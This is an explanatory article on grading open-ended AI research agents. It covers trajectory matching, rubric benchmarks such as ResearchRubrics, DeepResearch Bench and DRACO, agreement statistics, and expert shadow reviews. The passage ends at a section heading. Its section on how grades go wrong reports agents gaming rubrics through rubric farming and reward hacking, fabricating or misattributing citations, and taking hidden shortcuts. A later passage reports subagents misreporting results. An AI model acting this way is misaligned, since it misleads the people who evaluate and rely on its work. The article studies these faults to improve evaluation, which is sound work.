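# Grading open-ended research agents when many paths are valid

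## Research tasks with many valid paths

A research agent is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, that plans and uses tools over many steps to answer an open question. Unlike a plain chatbot, which answers from what it learned in training, a research agent can search the web, open pages, write and run programs, and use the results to choose its next step. Developers and buyers of these agents need to know how good their work is, but most research questions have no answer key.

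Research agents come in two kinds. The first kind, the deep-research agent, searches and writes a report. One sample prompt in *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a request for the environmental, economic and political factors behind the adoption of renewable energy in Asia. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes how one commercial agent handles such a request. A lead agent writes a plan and starts several subagents, each with its own part of the question. The subagents search in parallel and send back their findings, and the lead agent decides whether it needs more. A separate citation agent then attaches sources to the claims in the draft.

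An experimenting agent also runs code and writes a scientific paper. In one task from *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the agent has to find out how much hardware noise a certain quantum-computing method can tolerate before its output fails. It has to work out which experiment would settle the question, run it, and submit a paper with its code and run logs.

Both tasks are open. A closed question, such as what a company's revenue was in the third quarter, has a short answer that a program can match, though the matching can still go wrong. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published computations, partly because the grading program rejected 96.12 when the reference answer was 96.124991…. The score rose to 95% after the testers fixed this and other faults and gave the agent a less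 restrictive setup. This kind of mistake has a clear fix because the question has a right number.

Some research tasks have no reference answer but are still easy to score, because the agent only has to improve a fixed metric, such as the time it takes to train a small model. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that most tests of AI agents as AI researchers are of this type. These tests leave out choosing the hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle a question, and recognizing when an approach has failed and it is time to start over. Written reports are also hard to grade, because experts may disagree on whether a report is complete, the web pages it relies on change, and a longer text has more room for mistakes.

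### Why a recorded "correct" run does not help

If an agent's answer cannot be checked against a key, it may be possible to check the steps it took. The full record of a run is called a trajectory. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji et al., 2026) represents it as a sequence of steps (*a*, *o*, *m*), where *a* is the agent's action, *o* is the observation that came back and *m* is the agent's reasoning notes. A grader could record one good run as the reference trajectory and mark other runs by how closely they follow it.

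In an invented example, three agents research whether speed cameras reduce deaths on rural roads. The reference trajectory has four steps: search for review articles, open the best-known review, search for national accident statistics, and open the table of yearly deaths.

The first agent opens the table and then five evaluations by local road authorities. The second opens the review, then the table, and follows up three of the review's references. Both conclude that deaths fall near the cameras and that the evidence for the rest of the road is thin, which is correct in this invented literature. The third agent takes all four reference steps in order, but then misreads the figure for all roads as the figure for rural roads and wrongly reports that cameras have halved rural deaths.

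| Agent | Steps taken | Steps that match the reference | Share of the reference covered | Share of own steps that match | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 1 | 25% | 17% | Sound |
| Second | 5 | 2 | 50% | 40% | Sound |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 100% | 100% | False |

The only agent with a perfect score got the answer wrong. The two shares in the table are standard measures, recall and precision. *AuditKIT* (2026), which describes software that computes them, warns that they measure how closely an agent follows the reference, not whether it succeeds at the task, and that a list of calls does not show that the agent used the results.

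The same fault turns up in tasks far simpler than research. *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must add 20 units to a tank, where the expected step is a single filling of 20. Two fillings of 10 are also correct, but strict matching gives them a lower score. A filling of 20 followed by another of 10 contains the expected step but leaves the tank at the wrong level. The remedy there is to ignore the steps and compare the final level with the correct one, but a report on speed cameras has no equivalent value to check.

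*Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) reports an experiment in which one commercial deep-research agent received the same prompt ten times. Runs were compared by Jaccard overlap, which is the number of items two runs share divided by the number of distinct items in both together. The median overlap for cited web addresses was just over 0.01, about what two reports with 50 sources each would score if they had one source in common. For the organisations, AI models and other entities mentioned in the reports, the median was about 0.12. This does not prove that all ten reports were good, and two different addresses can carry the same fact. But it does mean that a recording of one run would be a very poor standard for grading the next run of the same agent.

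Some of the variation comes from the search engine, so an agent could not repeat the reference run exactly even with the same queries. *DR Tulu* (2025), a paper on training deep-research agents, includes a test that sent 100 queries to Google twice at nearly the same moment. On average, the two top-ten lists shared 7.67 results, of which 5.64 were in the same position. The lists differed more after a week.

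A more flexible form of matching lists several acceptable routes, as *AuditKIT* allows. *DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by using a language model to draft several plans for a task in advance. It keeps the milestones that a majority of the valid plans share and lets the agent take any route between them. Its tests covered tool-use and software-engineering tasks, where the necessary stages are fairly predictable. On the speed-camera question, the first agent did good work without a review article, but it would still lose marks if most of the plans included one.

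The trajectory is still useful for grading. A process check uses the agent's trajectory and files to assess whether its claims follow from what it did, without requiring a particular route. The first two agents pass because their conclusions rest on pages they opened and read correctly. The third fails at the point where it misread the table.

### Three views on what to grade

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one task, covering both what a report should do and what it should avoid. For the speed-camera report, a rubric might give five points for separating rural from urban roads, two for stating the years of the data, and minus four for presenting a figure for all roads as a rural one. An LLM judge is a language model that decides whether a report meets each criterion, or which of two reports is better.

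Supporters of rubric scoring say that a good report can be broken into parts that a judge can verify one at a time, even when no two good reports look alike. Once people have written the rubric, an LLM judge can apply it consistently to thousands of reports at low cost.

Supporters of expert review answer that the most important faults in research are ones nobody thought to list. They argue that someone who has worked on the question for months can tell whether the agent made progress on it, and that the grade should reflect that progress.

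A finished text shows only what the agent reported, so a grader should also check the process. The trajectory contains every command and result, and the grader should use it to find out whether the agent did the work behind the text and whether that work supports the claims.

In practice, evaluators combine the three. The LLM judge that Anthropic uses on its research agent scores accuracy, completeness and source quality. It also scores whether the agent used the right tools a reasonable number of times, which requires looking at the trajectory.

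### How a grade can go wrong

Gaming means raising the score without doing better work. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi et al.) describes a form called rubric farming, in which an agent that knows the criteria writes forward-looking but empty prose about hypotheses and never runs an informative experiment. An agent may do this because somebody told it the criteria, or because it learned to in training.

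The training method is reinforcement learning, in which a developer has a model attempt tasks many times and gives each attempt a numerical score, called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. It cannot distinguish a reward for better work from a reward for exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and the gaming that results is called reward hacking.

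Citation fabrication means citing a source that does not exist. The speed-camera report might cite a 2019 article with a plausible title in a real journal that never published it. A reader who looks for the article will quickly discover the problem. Citing a real article that does not support the claim is harder to catch, because somebody has to read the article. A third fault, misattribution, is the subject of *Beyond fabrication* (2026). The agent reports a real number or finding as if it came from a different source, run or experiment. For example, an agent that runs experiments might put the old method's accuracy in the new method's row. A check for invented numbers would miss this error because the number is in the logs.

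A hidden shortcut is an invalid or unauthorised step, such as skipped runs or a copied answer, that the final text does not reveal. One task in RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems, requires agents to train small models and use the results to predict how a model would perform with a larger computing budget. Shi and colleagues cite an agent that delivered the prediction without training models at different scales. The predicted number alone does not show whether the training runs took place. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a diagnosis of agents on 100 research tasks, places 33.5% of the failures it counts in a class that comprises shortcuts, manipulated metrics, concealed failures and conclusions fixed in advance. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) warn in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that shortcuts and flaws in the test can inflate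 or deflate a result, and that a pass or fail alone conceals both.

### Measuring agreement

Graders make mistakes, so researchers test grading methods too. Such a test, called a meta-evaluation, usually compares a method's verdicts with those of experts. Interpreting the result requires knowing the inter-annotator agreement, which is how often two human graders give the same verdict on the same item. A judge that matches an expert 60% of the time looks poor if experts match each other 90% of the time, but respectable if they match each other only 62% of the time.

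**Percentage agreement** is the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. Suppose that two people compare ten pairs of reports and may call a tie. They give the same verdict on six pairs, choose opposite winners on one, and on the other three one of them calls a tie while the other picks a winner. Strict counting gives 60%. Half credit for the three near-misses gives 75%. The choice can matter a great deal in practice. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, put the agreement between their experts at 55.0% under strict counting and at 82.9% with half credit for such ties. (Half credit alone could lift 55.0% to 77.5% at most, so something else must differ between the two counts.)

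**Cohen's kappa** corrects for agreement that would arise by luck. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement to expect by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Suppose an expert and an LLM judge each mark 90 of 100 criteria as met, and they agree on 84. If they had each handed out 90 passes at random, they would both say "met" on about 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the criteria and both say "not met" on about 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance alone yields 82% agreement. Kappa corrects for this, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no better than chance. Here it is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. If each grader had passed only half the criteria, chance would yield 50%, and the same 84% agreement would give a kappa of 0.68. A kappa of 0.72 is therefore a stronger result than 72% agreement, and a reader has to check which of the two a study reports.

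**Kendall's tau** compares two rankings. It is the number of pairs of items that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If experts rank four agents A, B, C, D and a judge ranks them A, C, B, D, the rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed ones −1. A variant called tau-b adjusts for ties. With few items, tau changes in large steps. For three agents and no ties, it can only be −1, −0.33, 0.33 or 1.

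The last distinction is between **ranking systems and ranking single reports**. Suppose agents X and Y each answer the same ten questions. An expert prefers X's reports on questions 1 to 6 and Y's on the rest, while a judge prefers X's on questions 5 to 10 and Y's on the rest. Both give X six wins out of ten, so they agree that X is the better system. But they agree on only two individual questions, 5 and 6, because the judge's errors cancel out in the total. Agreement about systems may be enough for somebody deciding which agent to buy, but not for a reader who wants to know whether a particular report is good, or for a developer using reinforcement learning, which rewards each attempt separately.

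## Scoring the report against a rubric

Rubric scoring breaks one hard judgment into many small ones. It also makes a grade much easier to dispute than an expert's overall impression, because the criteria are written down. Anyone who thinks a grade is unfair can name the criterion at fault and propose a better one.

Applying a rubric is also cheap. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method) of 100 research questions. Having a model grade one report cost $0.13 on average, so grading an agent on the whole benchmark costs about $13. Scores also change little when the grading is repeated. For *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from the search company Perplexity, an LLM judge graded each report five times, and the standard deviation of each agent's average score was at most 0.4 points out of 100.

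The judge sees only the report, so the route an agent took doesn't affect its score. The two speed-camera agents that did sound research can both score well even though they opened mostly different pages.

### From criteria to a score

Once somebody has written and weighted the criteria and the judge has decided on each one, a simple program adds up the verdicts:

score = (weights of desired criteria met + weights of undesired criteria avoided) / sum of all weights,

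where every weight counts without its sign. Here is the calculation for an invented speed-camera report:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats rural and urban roads separately | +5 | Met | 5 |
| Cites an evaluation by a road authority | +3 | Not met | 0 |
| States the years of the data | +2 | Met | 2 |
| Presents a figure for all roads as a rural one | −4 | Committed | 0 |
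| Total | 14 | | 7 |

The report scores 7/14, or 50%.

If the agent adds a sentence citing a county road authority's evaluation that does not exist, the judge finds a citation of the right kind and marks the second criterion as met. The score rises to 10/14, or 71%, even though the report is now worse. A judge that reads only the report cannot tell that the evaluation does not exist. Sharma and colleagues instructed their judge to rely only on what is explicitly in the document.

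Benchmarks differ in how they count faults. Sharma and colleagues and *DRACO* subtract the penalties from the points earned and divide by the positive weights alone. The same report then gets (5 + 2 − 4)/10, or 30%, and the invented source raises it to 60%. Let *P* be the sum of the positive weights, *N* the sum of the negative weights without their signs, *p* the positive points earned and *n* the penalties incurred. The first formula is (*p* + *N* − *n*)/(*P* + *N*), and the one used by Sharma and colleagues and *DRACO* is (*p* − *n*)/*P*. Both rise with *p* − *n*, so they rank reports on any one task in the same order. But an empty report, which contains no faults, gets 4/14 (29%) under the first formula and zero under the second. Averages over many tasks can also differ, because some rubrics have more penalties than others. A percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which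 formula produced it.

### Criteria written by people

Sharma and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, released *ResearchRubrics* in November 2025. It has 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria, with 20 to 43 criteria per prompt. People wrote every criterion without a model's help. The benchmark took over 2,800 hours of labour, or more than an hour per criterion.

Three people worked on each prompt. One drafted the prompt and its criteria, a second returned them for revision until they were good enough, and a third made the final adjustments. In the paper's example, the draft criterion "Did it talk about different stuff like politics?" is worth one point. The final version requires at least five areas of society and is worth five points. Weights run from −5 to +5. Criteria weighted 4 or 5 in either direction are mandatory, meaning that a report that fails one is fundamentally flawed.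 The rest are optional.

The paper calls these writers experts, meaning people with a strong background in science or engineering who are good at designing tasks. They chose subjects they knew but were not specialists in the field of each prompt. This probably matters little for a prompt about choosing a camera, but it could matter more for the 13% of prompts that ask for historical analysis.

About 39% of the criteria are implicit, meaning they cover things a well-informed reader would expect but the prompt does not ask for. For example, an explanation of a medical treatment should mention side effects. Another 28% check whether the report meets the prompt's explicit requests. Only 3.5% concern references, so citation quality has little effect on a report's score.

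The judge gives one of three verdicts: satisfied (full weight), partially satisfied (half weight) or not satisfied (no weight). On this scale, Google's Gemini Deep Research scored 67.7%, OpenAI's agent 66.4% and Perplexity's 56.6%. When partial satisfaction counted as failure, the scores fell to 61.5%, 59.7% and 48.7%.

Implicit criteria accounted for 45–49% of the failures in an average task, but they are also the largest group in the benchmark, so agents failed them only somewhat more often than expected from their number alone. Sharma and colleagues take the 45–49% figure as evidence of a fundamental limit in how current agents are built, which seems too strong.

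To test the judge, nine human annotators graded the same 303 reports. The paper measures agreement by macro F1. For each verdict, precision is the share of times the judge gave it that the human did too, and recall is the share of times the human gave it that the judge did too. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and macro F1 is the average F1 over the verdicts, with 1 as a perfect match. Three judge models scored 0.72 to 0.76 with yes/no verdicts, but only 0.53 to 0.57 with three verdicts.

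The wording of the criteria affected these numbers. Many criteria contain short examples in brackets, such as the names of relevant laws. Agreement was 0.01 to 0.04 higher with the examples than without them. In another test, a language model rewrote each criterion to be more detailed, and yes/no agreement dropped to between 0.51 and 0.56. However, the model was instructed to write a single sentence of about 100 words, with many added examples and definitions. The result is a good reason not to lengthen criteria this way, but it does not show that a model cannot write short, clear ones.

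Longer reports tended to score higher. The correlation between length and score was between 0.20 and 0.28 for the Gemini and OpenAI agents, whose reports averaged about 7,500 and 6,300 words. A long report has more room to meet criteria, so we would expect some correlation even with a perfect judge. The judge may also favour length itself. Sharma and colleagues note that separating the two explanations would take an experiment that varies length while keeping information fixed.

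### Criteria written by the judge

More than an hour per criterion is a lot of work, and every new question needs a new rubric. Du and colleagues had people with a PhD or long professional experience propose the questions for *DeepResearch Bench*, but they left the criteria to the LLM judge. Their method is called RACE, for Reference-based Adaptive Criteria-driven Evaluation, and it works as follows:

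1. The judge reads the question and divides the total weight among four fixed dimensions: comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. It does this several times, and a program averages the results.
2. For each dimension, the judge writes criteria that suit this question and gives them weights that add up to 1.
3. The judge reads the report alongside a reference report on the same question and scores both on every criterion.
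4. A program combines the criterion scores into dimension scores, and the dimension scores into one total for each report.
5. The final score is *S*(report) / (*S*(report) + *S*(reference)), usually multiplied by 100.

If the report's total is 8 and the reference's is 7, the final score is 100 × 8/15, or 53.3. A score of 50 means the judge found the two equally good.

The judge scores each report against a reference because, in preliminary tests, it gave uniformly high scores to reports it read in isolation, which hid the differences between them. When Du and colleagues dropped the reference, the judge's agreement with human preferences between pairs of reports fell from 71.3% to 66.6%. Using one fixed set of criteria for all questions lowered it to 68.3%. Dropping the weights made almost no difference (71.1%), so tuning them carefully may not help much, at least in this setup.

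The reference reports came from the April 2025 version of Gemini Deep Research. A score of 50 on this benchmark therefore means performing as well as that version, which gets easier as agents improve. Sharma and colleagues object that the method is circular, because a model writes the criteria and then applies them to compare one model's report with another's.

The formula also pushes the scores of good reports closer together. Suppose the judge scores out of 10 and gives the reference an 8. Even a perfect report then gets only 10/18, or 55.6. A small lead near the top of the ranking may therefore reflect a larger difference in quality than it seems to, or the scale may have little room left to measure a difference.

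One clear advantage of relative scoring is that changing the judge affects the scores less. In RACE, a strict judge also gives the reference report a lower score, so most of the strictness cancels out. *DeepResearch Bench* switched its judge from Gemini 2.5 Pro to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in May 2026 because Google was about to retire the Gemini model, according to the project page. The four deep-research agents in the original paper had scored between 40.2 and 48.9, and each is within about one point of its old score on the new leaderboard, as reproduced in the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) from the Chinese company Meituan. By contrast, in *DRACO*, which has no reference reports, the leading agent gets 70.5% from one judge and 50.4% from another.

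### Criteria taken from expert articles

*DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the *DeepResearch Bench* team, argues that criteria written by models can drift away from what experts care about, and that criteria written by people are often too coarse. It gives the example of a medical benchmark criterion that asks for a brief description of the common causes of muscle weakness in infants. A judge that does not know the causes will accept wrong ones. This is a serious problem for research questions, because the answers are often things the judge has never seen.

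Their remedy is to put the answer into the criterion. A criterion should ask whether the report attributes the loss of labour in small cities to a mismatch in the structure of jobs, rather than whether it "gave reasons for labor loss". The judge then only has to compare two statements and needs no knowledge of labour markets.

The answers come from 132 openly licensed review articles and reports by experts. For each article, a language model drafts a research task and a list of criteria, then grades the article itself against the list. If the article scores below 90% on either facts or analysis, the model has probably made something up and must start again. Annotators then remove redundant and illogical criteria, and specialists check that the remaining ones are essential to the question. This leaves 9,430 yes/no criteria, about 71 per task, all weighted equally. The specialists spent more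 than 400 hours on this, or roughly two and a half minutes per criterion.

The agents must not use the source article. According to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*, a criterion counts as −1 if the sentence that would satisfy it cites that article.

Inventing a source helps an agent much less here. In the speed-camera example, the second criterion would name the finding the report should contain, such as a 20% fall in deaths near the cameras. A made-up evaluation would earn the points only if its result matched that finding, though a true finding with a false source would still pass.

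The best agent in the first test, OpenAI's, passed 45.4% of the criteria. It scored 89.2% on presentation but only 40.0% on recalling information. Li and colleagues conclude that there is a large gap between agents and human experts, but their comparison is not quite fair to the agents, because the source article scores well on criteria that were drawn from it. Another expert who wrote about the same question without having read that article would probably miss some of its 71 points too, and it would be useful to know how many.

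### Questions from real users

Even an excellent rubric can test the wrong thing if nobody asks the questions it covers. The 100 tasks in *DRACO* began as requests to Perplexity's research agent in September and October 2025. They came from requests after which the user gave a thumbs-down or otherwise seemed unhappy, on the theory that these were hard.

A language model turned what users typed into the finished tasks by removing personal details, then adding context and widening the scope. One request, a string of keywords about three cameras, became a detailed brief from a professional photographer in New York who is changing camera systems. Another model-run filter kept only tasks for which several experts would agree on what makes a good answer. This makes grading more reliable but removes the questions on which experts disagree, which are among the most open-ended that people ask.

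Twenty-six specialists, including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts, wrote the criteria with a model's help. A first draft typically took 45 to 60 minutes, and a colleague then reviewed it. Tasks went back for revision if Perplexity's agent scored above 90% on the rubric, and about 45% of them did. The final set has 3,934 criteria, about 39 per task. Half of them check facts, and 415 describe faults.

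*DRACO* can deduct 500 points for a dangerous medical recommendation, as many as a report earns by meeting 25 criteria at the highest positive weight of 20. It raises negative totals to zero, so a report with one such fault will often score zero. This suits medicine, where good formatting cannot make up for advice that might kill someone. *DRACO* also publishes an unweighted pass rate, the share of desired criteria met and faults avoided, for readers who don't trust the weights.

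Perplexity's agent came first with 70.5%. The result deserves some suspicion because Perplexity made the benchmark, but two design choices worked against its agent. The tasks came from requests that had left Perplexity's own users dissatisfied, and the rubrics got harder wherever its agent did well.

The top four systems rank in the same order under all three judges, but the paper describes the ranking as stable without limiting that claim to the top four. Further down, OpenAI's o3-based agent is 5.4 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 when Gemini 3 Pro is the judge, and 9.3 points behind when Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the judge. Repeating the grading with the same judge, as in the five runs that differed so little, does not reveal disagreement between judges.

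### Choosing a design

People debating whether humans or models should write the criteria tend to overlook where the content comes from. In *DeepResearch Bench II*, a model drafts every criterion from an expert's article, and a specialist checks the result. In RACE, the model works only from the question and its own knowledge. The mixed approach of *DeepResearch Bench II* and *DRACO* looks like the best value at present. One risk is what Sharma and colleagues call anchoring, where reviewers who start from a model's draft may correct its mistakes without noticing what it left out.

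Full automation allows far larger rubrics. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) derives 44,102 criteria for 144 tasks, or about 306 per task, from the links between topics in Wikipedia. By contrast, ResearchQA has about 7.5 criteria for each of its 21,400 questions, many of them drawn from survey papers, according to *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A list of 300 criteria measures coverage in detail, but it also favours the report that mentions the most things, when a reader may prefer a report that picks out the ten that matter.

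Models can also learn to write better criteria. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), criteria from a generator trained on human preferences gave a more useful training signal than GPT-5's criteria or a general list written by people.

The evidence favours yes/no grades over three-level ones, though less strongly than it first appears. Agreement drops with three verdicts partly because random guessing scores lower. If all verdicts were equally common, guessing would give a macro F1 of about 0.5 with two verdicts and 0.33 with three. But judges also have to decide what counts as "partially", and people draw that line in different places. The drawback of yes/no grading is that a report that names four of five required items gets no credit for that requirement. *DeepResearch Bench II* avoids this by splitting such a requirement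 into five criteria, which gives partial credit without a vague middle grade.

A fixed list for all tasks makes scores easy to compare and needs no extra work for a new question, but it can cover only general qualities, such as clear structure or sufficient evidence. Fixed criteria also agreed less well with people in Du and colleagues' test, which is mild evidence against them. Some benchmarks combine fixed and task-specific criteria. *DEER* pairs a list of 101 items with expert guidance for each task, and *RubricAtlas* (2026) uses expert reports to derive criteria for each type of research rather than each question.

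For agents that run experiments, only the general categories of rubric items are fairly predictable. *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (2026) describes task-specific yes/no questions about whether the agent built the proposed method and the baselines, prepared the right data, computed the specified measures and tested for statistical significance. Human annotators checked that each question was necessary for a valid investigation and that a grader could answer it from the agent's outputs.

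### Where scores stand

Scores have risen since these benchmarks appeared, at very different rates.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Criteria per task | Source of the criteria | Best score at release | Higher score since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ResearchRubrics* | 101 | 26 | People | 61.5% (yes/no), November 2025 | 79.8% (yes/no), September 2026 |
| *DeepResearch Bench* | 100 | Up to 25 | The judge | 48.9, June 2025 | 56.0, September 2026 (new judge) |
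| *DeepResearch Bench II* | 132 | 71 | Expert articles | 45.4%, January 2026 | 51.4%, September 2026 (new judge) |
| *DRACO* | 100 | 39 | Experts with a model's help | 70.5%, February 2026 | – |

The September scores for *ResearchRubrics* and *DeepResearch Bench II* are for Meituan's LongCat agent. On *ResearchRubrics*, the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* lists scores of 74.2% for ChatGPT's current research agent, 72.9% for Claude's and 64.9% for Gemini's. These comparisons are approximate because not every agent has a grade for every task. Meituan's team also tested versions of its system on parts of the same benchmarks, which can tailor the design to those benchmarks. Mercor's undated *DeepResearch Bench II* leaderboard shows a top score of 56.1% on a slightly smaller, 130-task version.

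LongCat passes 79.5% of the implicit criteria in *ResearchRubrics*, less than a year after such criteria were said to reveal a fundamental limit. Criteria that contain the answer have proved harder, because an agent can learn what a good report generally covers but still has to find each particular fact. LongCat meets only 46.4% of the information-recall criteria in *DeepResearch Bench II*.

Readability has not kept up with other improvements. LongCat's readability score in RACE is 49.96, so the judge rates its reports about as readable as those of the April 2025 reference agent. According to the technical report, the system prioritizes coverage of the requirements, and its reports can be lengthy, dense or repetitive. This is roughly what one would expect when developers measure progress by the number of criteria met.

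### Good answers that nobody foresaw

A rubric's author cannot think of everything. A good but unexpected report can lose marks for lacking something the author considered necessary, and an important finding can earn nothing because no criterion mentions it.

Carefully worded criteria avoid much of the first problem. The first speed-camera agent would lose marks under a criterion that requires a review article, but not under one that requires the report to describe the strength of the evidence. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of everyday and professional tasks, grades recommendations this way. Its criteria check whether the agent compared the options in depth and respected the user's constraints, but do not require it to choose a particular option. Sharma and colleagues tell their judge to accept correct answers beyond the examples listed in a criterion.

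The damage is also limited, because a report that misses one optional criterion out of 26 loses a few percent at most. In a ranking of agents, these losses largely cancel out if every agent gives unexpected answers equally often. But they put an agent that is more original than its competitors at a disadvantage, and some buyers are looking for such an agent.

Rewording a criterion cannot remove the trade-off between allowing unexpected good answers and rejecting bad ones. A criterion that asks for "reasons for labor loss" leaves room for a good explanation that the author never considered, but a judge without the relevant knowledge will also accept a bad one. A criterion that states the expected reason excludes both. Specific criteria work better where experts have largely settled the answer, as in a review of established findings, but where they have not, such criteria reward agreement with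 whichever expert wrote the source article.

A rubric gives no credit for an important finding that none of its criteria mention. Whoever writes the rubric could add a criterion that rewards any valuable result not on the list, but the judge would then need to know the field well enough to tell whether a result is new and whether it matters. The rubric was meant to make that knowledge unnecessary.

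## Asking experts to judge

In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents worked on the research questions of unpublished papers. In two of the reviews, specialists noticed things that a rubric's author would probably have missed.

Viet Nguyen, of the University of Toronto, reviewed an agent's paper that proposed a test for detecting drops in a model's accuracy. Nguyen saw that the test was either identical to one that another team had already published or part of a third team's method. A rubric's author could have included this objection only by guessing in advance which existing method the agent would repeat.

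David Africa, of the UK AI Security Institute, reviewed an agent's paper on giving language models personality traits. The agent had trained a model on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait by counting typical words, which Africa called "a weak and potentially circular measure". But Africa also credited the agent with an unexpected finding. Training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave in general, but the agent found that training only on the style of such answers did not. Africa knew of no published paper with this result.

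All of these remarks depend on knowing the literature, including what is missing from it. A language model may know the literature too, but its judgment is usually tested by comparing it with that of experts. Supporters of expert review therefore think it is better to ask experts directly when a decision matters enough. A specialist can also reject a paper for one fatal flaw, while a rubric would deduct only a few points, or none if it didn't cover the flaw.

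### Ways to collect a judgment

In the simplest protocol, blind pairwise preference, an expert reads two reports on the same question without knowing which systems wrote them and picks the better one. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, 16 people with at least a master's degree did this, weighing usefulness, coherence, completeness and fit to the question. At least three judged each pair, and the majority decided. Seven PhD-level experts compared literature surveys in a similar way for *Deep Literature Survey Automation with an Iterative Workflow* (2025), which argues that such choices are more stable than absolute scores.

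An expert's preference between two reports does not show whether either is good. Preferences can also be largely a matter of taste. In a small test for *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026), two raters agreed on only 13 of 20 pairs.

Scores on named dimensions can show differences that a single overall score would hide. Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, had ten paid raters with postgraduate degrees score 40 research ideas without knowing where they came from. Ideas from the team's own method and ideas from Claude tied on overall quality, at 4.03, but Claude's were more coherent and promising, while the team's were more novel and feasible.

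Conference peer review is the best-known version of this protocol, and developers have used it to test AI-written papers. Reviewers don't know who wrote a paper and hold it to the same standard as human work, but they may have only a few hours and know little about the exact topic. On two occasions, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent the same papers to two separate committees. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the results imply that a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

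A reviewer who has worked on the question is much harder to find, but should give a better-informed verdict. Hwang and colleagues asked experts to write five questions each, ideally from their own research, and then judge the answers. Kirgis and colleagues went further and used questions that the reviewers had spent months trying to answer.

### Two papers judged by the people who set the question

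Kirgis and colleagues call their method a shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of a strong paper that is not yet public, so the answer isn't on the web or in the agent's training data. That paper's authors then review the agent's attempt as they would a conference submission.

The study used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first, the Personas paper, is about whether researchers can treat a model's personality traits as directions in the space of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If so, they could measure, strengthen and combine traits by changing the weights. The second is about TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data such as patient records. These models become less accurate, without warning, when new data differ from the examples they have seen. The agent had to design an alarm for this that works without the right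 answers and uses a property specific to this kind of model.

The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and they helped set the budgets. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 with OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent framework. It had $3,000 to spend on the model, additional credit for graphics processors, and web access. It could also get feedback on drafts from a subagent that saw only the finished PDF and from three external AI reviewing tools.

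The deadline was five days, but the team extended it to six when the agents handed in drafts that their own reviewer had rated "Weak Reject". People intervened two other times, once to work around a software bug and once to ask for a more readable version of each paper.

The agents did the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, fixed crashing machines and produced complete papers. The literature reviews impressed both reviewers, who noted that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own. The team read the logs and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to strengthen their case. Subagents misreported results five times, but the lead agent caught all five before the final draft.

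Both papers were nevertheless clear rejections:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The Personas agent picked five traits, such as "formal" and "cheerful", without a principled reason, and its findings did not hold when it expanded the list to ten. In its main result, the agent conceded that changing the weights worked no better than an existing technique, so Africa asked what the approach was for. The training texts were few and mostly handmade. Africa found the prose so dense and hedged that it was hard to tell what the agent had done.

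The TabPFN agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal could. Nguyen called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". In Nguyen's experience these signals do fail, so the experiments were probably right, but the conclusion did not follow from them. The agent's alternative test did well on artificial changes to the data, but on real changes its AUROC (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) fell from 0.76 to 0.60.

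The logs help explain the results. The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent gave up on six approaches within 14 hours and never looked for another. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent. Both also exceeded the conference's page limit, which alone would have led to rejection.

The agents' AI reviewers had already raised many of the experts' objections, including the one about hand-picked traits, but the experts also said which problems mattered. The AI reviews listed the fatal problems alongside many small ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight, usually responding with another caveat. The AI reviewers were also more lenient than the experts, and one of the external tools recommended accepting early drafts. Both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether the stricter AI reviewers can recognise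 a good one.

### How far two cases go

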